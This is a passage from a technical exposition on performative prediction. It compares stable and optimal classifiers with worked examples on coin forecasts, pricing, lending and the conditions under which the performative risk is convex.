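Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L_z per unit of movement in the record. Then every stable classifier and every optimal classifier satisfy

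‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2L_zL/γ.

To see why, write r for the distance between the two.

1. θ_S minimises the expected loss on its own data, so strong convexity gives DPR(θ_S, θ_O) ≥ PR(θ_S) + (γ/2)r².
2. θ_O is optimal, so PR(θ_S) ≥ PR(θ_O).
3. The data induced by θ_S and θ_O are at most Lr apart, so the loss of θ_O differs by at most L_zLr between them. Hence DPR(θ_S, θ_O) ≤ PR(θ_O) + L_zLr.

Together these give (γ/2)r² ≤ L_zLr, and dividing by γr/2 gives the bound. Steps 1 and 3 also limit the difference in performative risk. It is at most L_zLr − (γ/2)r², which is never more than

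(L_zL)²/(2γ).

Halving the response L therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues give a looser bound on the risk, 2L_zL(L_θ + L_zL)/γ, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters.

For the coin, γ = 2, L = 0.1 and L_z = 2 if forecasts can use any θ from 0 to 1. The two classifiers are then at most 0.2 apart, and their risks differ by at most 0.01. The actual differences are 0.028 and 0.000617. The looser bound on the risk difference is 0.64, which is useless because predicting 1/2 every time has a loss of only 0.25. Most of the slack in the 0.01 bound comes from L_z. Step 3 involves only the loss of the optimal classifier, for which L_z is 0.5, and that value lowers the bound to 0.000625, almost exactly the actual difference. But a forecaster who doesn't know the optimum can't use this value.

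If the loss is convex but has no curvature, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty. With a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖², the argument above shows that a stable classifier of the penalised problem has a risk at most

γ‖θ_O‖²/2 + (L_zL)²/(2γ)

above the optimum. A larger γ increases the first term, which is the cost of the penalty, and reduces the second. The best choice of γ makes the sum L_zL‖θ_O‖, which is small when the response is weak. Retraining may need a larger γ than this to converge.

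### When the only stable classifier is the worst one

Miller and colleagues construct a problem in which retraining converges to the classifier with the highest performative risk. The loss is −βθ · z + (γ/2)‖θ‖², and deploying θ makes every record equal Lθ. Substituting z = Lθ gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − Lβ)‖θ‖² = γ(½ − ρ)‖θ‖².

If ρ is below 1, the contraction theorem applies and θ = 0 is the only stable classifier. But if ρ is above ½, the risk falls in every direction away from 0. So for ρ between ½ and 1, retraining reliably leads to θ = 0, which has the highest risk of all the available classifiers.

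The table shows retraining for γ = β = 1, L = 0.8 and θ between −1 and 1. Only differences in loss matter here, so a negative loss has no special meaning.

| Deployed θ | Performative risk | Best candidate on these data | Candidate's loss in the backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | 0.800 | −0.320 |
| 0.800 | −0.192 | 0.640 | −0.205 |
| 0.640 | −0.123 | 0.512 | −0.131 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every backtest shows an improvement, and every deployment makes the loss worse.

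This does not contradict the distance bound. If the menu is a ball of radius R around 0, the loss changes by up to βR per unit of movement in the record, so L_z = βR and the bound is 2ρR. When ρ is above ½, this is more than R. Every classifier on the menu is within R of 0, so the bound excludes none of them. In the table's example, the bound on the risk is 0.32 and the true difference is 0.30, so even the sharper of the two bounds could not have been much tighter. The difference grows with R², so a large enough menu makes it arbitrarily large.

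*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller who sells less at higher prices. Suppose a price of θ leads to sales of 100 − 2θ, and prices can range from 0 to 50. A seller who takes current sales as fixed will charge the maximum whenever there are any sales. At a price of 50 nobody buys, so every price appears to earn nothing and the seller has no reason to move, which makes 50 stable. It is the only stable price and it earns nothing, whereas a price of 25 would earn 1,250. The distance bound does not apply because the loss, which is minus the revenue, has no curvature in the price when sales are held fixed.

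### When the risk itself is convex

If the performative risk is convex, a lender can search for the optimum directly without getting stuck at a merely local minimum. A convex loss alone does not guarantee that the performative risk is convex.

Miller and colleagues therefore also assume mixture dominance, which means that the decoupled risk DPR(θ, φ) is convex in the deployed classifier θ for any fixed classifier φ.

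To see why location families satisfy it when the loss is convex in the record, write z = z₀ + Mθ. Deploying the blend aθ + (1 − a)θ' moves each record to

a(z₀ + Mθ) + (1 − a)(z₀ + Mθ'),

which is the same blend of the two positions the record would otherwise have had. Convexity in the record means that the loss at the blended position is at most the blend of the two losses, and averaging over all records gives mixture dominance.

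For a yes-or-no outcome with probability r(θ) and squared loss, mixture dominance is a stricter condition. The expected loss of a forecast φ is r(θ)(1 − 2φ) + φ². Since 1 − 2φ is positive for some forecasts and negative for others, r must be both convex and concave, which means linear. The payment app's S-shaped response is not linear, so it violates mixture dominance. Its performative risk is 4θ²(1 − θ)², so its stable forecasts include both the best forecasts, 0 and 1, with risk 0, and the worst, ½, with risk ¼.

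Even with mixture dominance, the loss must be curved enough. The product −θφ is linear in each variable separately, but setting φ = θ gives −θ², which is concave. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if

γ ≥ 2Lβ,

or equivalently ρ ≤ ½. The proof splits the change in risk from θ to θ' into two parts:

PR(θ') − PR(θ) = [DPR(θ', θ') − DPR(θ', θ)] + [DPR(θ', θ) − DPR(θ, θ)].

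Strong convexity puts the first bracket at least (γ/2)‖θ' − θ‖² above its linear approximation at θ, and mixture dominance puts the second bracket at or above its linear approximation. But the slope in the first bracket uses the data from θ' instead of θ. Correcting for this lowers the bound by at most Lβ‖θ' − θ‖², which leaves a curvature of at least γ − 2Lβ. For the coin, this lower bound is 2 − 4s, which equals the second derivative of its risk.

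The example with the worst stable classifier shows that ½ is the right threshold in general. For particular location families, the risk can stay convex above ½ when the loss also curves upwards in the record. With the loss ½(z − θ)² and records that average kθ, the risk is ½(1 − k)²θ² plus a constant, which is convex for every k. Miller and colleagues describe an election forecast in which predicting a large margin discourages people from voting and shifts the result by μ · θ. The forecast error is linear in θ, so its expected square is convex however large μ is.

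They simulated this kind of response at strengths of 0.01 and 100. At 0.01, gradient methods that ignore the feedback came close to the lowest risk. At 100, those methods made no progress, but a two-stage form of the plug-in method described earlier still worked well. For a location family where records and classifiers each have about d entries, the two-stage method needs a number of records proportional to d/Δ to come within Δ of the lowest risk. Methods that only compare the losses of different deployments need about d²/Δ² records.

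The two-stage method also gave a more accurate classifier in the credit simulation at a response strength of 0.0001. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable classifiers have much higher risk even when the response is weak. That seems unlikely, because under their condition γ ≥ 2Lβ, the earlier bound on the difference in risk is at most L_z²L/(4β), which is 0.00005 for β = 2 and weights of length 2. The gradient methods had probably not yet reached the stable classifier.

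*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with conditions that only have to hold on the data induced by the optimum. However, its results also assume that the optimum is stable. In the coin example, the optimum is stable only at s = 0, where nobody responds.

### When direction matters and size does not

The pricing example has γ = 0, so it fails the condition γ ≥ 2Lβ, yet its risk, 2θ² − 100θ, is convex. Cyffers and colleagues observe that the risk is convex whenever higher prices reduce demand, however strong the effect, but would be concave if higher prices increased demand even slightly.

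Cyffers and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. Suppose a lender scores applicants by θ · x and wants high scores for people who will repay. The features of repayers stay the same, while those of defaulters shift by Mθ. Whether someone repays does not change. The loss is Φ(θ · x) for a repayer and Φ(−θ · x) for a defaulter, where Φ is convex and never increases, as with the logistic and hinge losses. After the shift, a defaulter's loss is

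Φ(−θ · x − θ · Mθ).

If M is positive semidefinite, meaning that θ · Mθ is never negative, the expression in brackets is concave in θ. A convex, nonincreasing function of a concave function is convex, so the performative risk is convex however large M is. The condition means that defaulters move towards higher scores, which makes them harder to tell apart from repayers.

Their theorem also includes squared loss, but that case requires a further condition, such as the defaulters' features averaging zero before the shift, as in the example they plot. Suppose instead that there is one feature, equal to 1 for repayers and −3 for defaulters, with equal numbers of each, and M = 1. The risk is not convex, because at θ = 1.5 it is 0.906, which is more than 0.75, the average of the risks at 1 and 2.

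The result depends on the two groups responding differently. If everyone's features shift by the same Mθ and the lender can choose the intercept freely, changing the intercept cancels the shift exactly. A stable classifier is then also optimal, however strong the response. If repayers and defaulters both move up but the lender cannot choose the intercept freely, the theorem does not apply, because the repayers' loss Φ(θ · x + θ · Mθ) may not be convex.

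When M is symmetric and positive definite, Cyffers and colleagues show that the defaulters' shift is also the most damaging one that an adversary could choose within a certain budget. For M = kI, the adversary may move each defaulter by up to k‖θ‖. Large weights thus give people more reason to move, and the optimal classifier has smaller weights when the response is strong. If a share p of applicants repay and the two groups have mean features μ₁ and μ₀ before the shift, the optimum satisfies

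‖θ_O‖ ≤ ‖pμ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀‖/((1 − p)k).

Doubling k halves this limit. It may also explain why a penalty on large weights can help a lender who otherwise ignores the feedback.

To find the optimum, the lender needs the slope of the performative risk, which for a location family is

S(θ) + Mᵀ × (the average slope of the loss in the record).

Both averages come from records collected under the current classifier, so M is the only other quantity to learn. In the classification problem, the second average includes only the defaulters. Cyffers and colleagues compared gradient steps that include this term (the full gradient) with steps that use S alone. In a simulation with two normally distributed groups, the methods performed equally well when neither group responded to the classifier, and the full gradient did better when one group did. Using S with a penalty on large weights performed between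 the two. The full gradient also did better on housing data, where simulated sellers adjusted three features to make a house look more expensive, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift.

In another simulation, the researchers estimated M from successive deployments instead of assuming it was known, and got very similar results. They have no proof that this version converges. Because the simulated people were designed to respond linearly, the experiments show that the method can exploit a linear shift, but not that real applicants or sellers would respond linearly.

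### A convex risk and a convex stable set

If the performative risk is convex, the optimal classifiers form a convex set. This doesn't carry over to the stable classifiers. In the earlier example where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome is 2θ − ½, the stable forecasts are 0, ½ and 1. Under the loss ½(θ − y)², the performative risk is

½(θ − ½)²,

which is convex. The forecast ½ has zero risk, while 0 and 1 have the highest risk on the menu. A forecaster who minimises the risk finds ½, but one who retrains from any other starting point ends up at 0 or 1.

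The stable set can also be convex when the risk is not. In Miller and colleagues' example with ρ between ½ and 1, the stable set is a single point, but the risk is concave. Even when both are convex, we may learn little about a classifier's loss from knowing that it is stable. In another of their examples, the outcome is random with mean θx and standard deviation θx, for a positive feature x and any θ ≥ 0. Every θ correctly predicts the mean outcome it produces, so every θ is stable. If the loss is half the squared error, the risk is ½θ² times the average of x², so only θ = 0 is optimal.

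### Stable mixtures that are also optimal

Choosing at random among classifiers can be both stable and optimal. Farina and Perdomo show this for the school that helps students with a predicted dropout risk of at least ½ and retrains on all past data. If each classifier is equally likely to be chosen, the average loss is 0.253 after 1,000 rounds and approaches the optimal 0.25.

A fixed prediction of ½ has a squared loss of ¼ whether students stay or drop out. An ε-stable mixture's loss can exceed the loss of this prediction on the same data by at most ε, so it is at most ¼ + ε. No prediction has a loss below ¼ on its own data, so every ε-stable mixture is within ε of optimal here. The same argument works whenever the optimal classifier's loss does not depend on which classifier produced the data. Stable mixtures are not optimal in general, as Farina and Perdomo point out. A mixture that always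 deploys the worst stable classifier in Miller and colleagues' example is still stable.

### Which should a lender aim for?

The optimal classifier has the lower loss, but the lender may achieve it by changing people's lives in ways they would not choose. Suppose two lenders each publish a single default risk θ for all their borrowers and charge more interest when θ is higher. The loss is squared error, and the default rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ for the first lender and 0.4 + 0.5θ for the second.

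| | Stable forecast | Default rate | Risk | Optimal forecast | Default rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Second lender | 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 | 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The optimal forecast halves the default rate at the first lender but raises it at the second. In both cases, the loss falls when borrowers become more predictable, whether they repay or default. Both optimal forecasts are also wrong as probabilities, by 20 percentage points at the first lender and 10 at the second.

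Including the harm in the lender's loss changes the optimal forecast but not the stable one. If the second lender adds a penalty of 1 for every default, its optimal forecast moves from 1 to 0 and its default rate falls from 90% to 40%. The stable forecast remains 0.8, because retraining takes the current defaults as given, so the penalty is the same for every candidate forecast. Miller and colleagues make this point for any penalty that depends only on the data. They conclude that a decision-maker who wants socially desirable outcomes must anticipate how people will respond. The stable forecast leaves 80% of the second lender's borrowers in default, which is a strong argument against treating stability as the neutral or harmless choice.

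The case for stability is mainly practical. By retraining, the second lender can find its stable forecast of 0.8 from observed defaults alone, without knowing that each unit of θ adds 0.5 to the default rate. It then has no reason to retrain again. To find the optimum, the lender needs to know the response, and a wrong model of it can give a nearly correct stable forecast but a badly wrong optimal one, as an earlier example showed. Kirev and colleagues show that learning from data collected before deployment is impossible if the response can be arbitrary, and their estimate of performative risk takes the form of the response as given. A lender could experiment instead, but Zhao notes that methods without strong assumptions about the shape of the risk may have to explore the whole menu. In lending, that would mean charging some people interest rates that the lender expects to be harmful.

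If the response is weak enough for (L_zL)²/(2γ) to be negligible, and the loss already includes the outcomes that matter, a lender gives up almost nothing by aiming for stability. If the response is stronger, the lender should at least record the performative risk of every classifier it deploys, which it can do without a model of the response. In the example where retraining leads to the worst classifier, the risk rises from −0.300 to −0.192 after the first retraining, and the lender could go back to the previous classifier.
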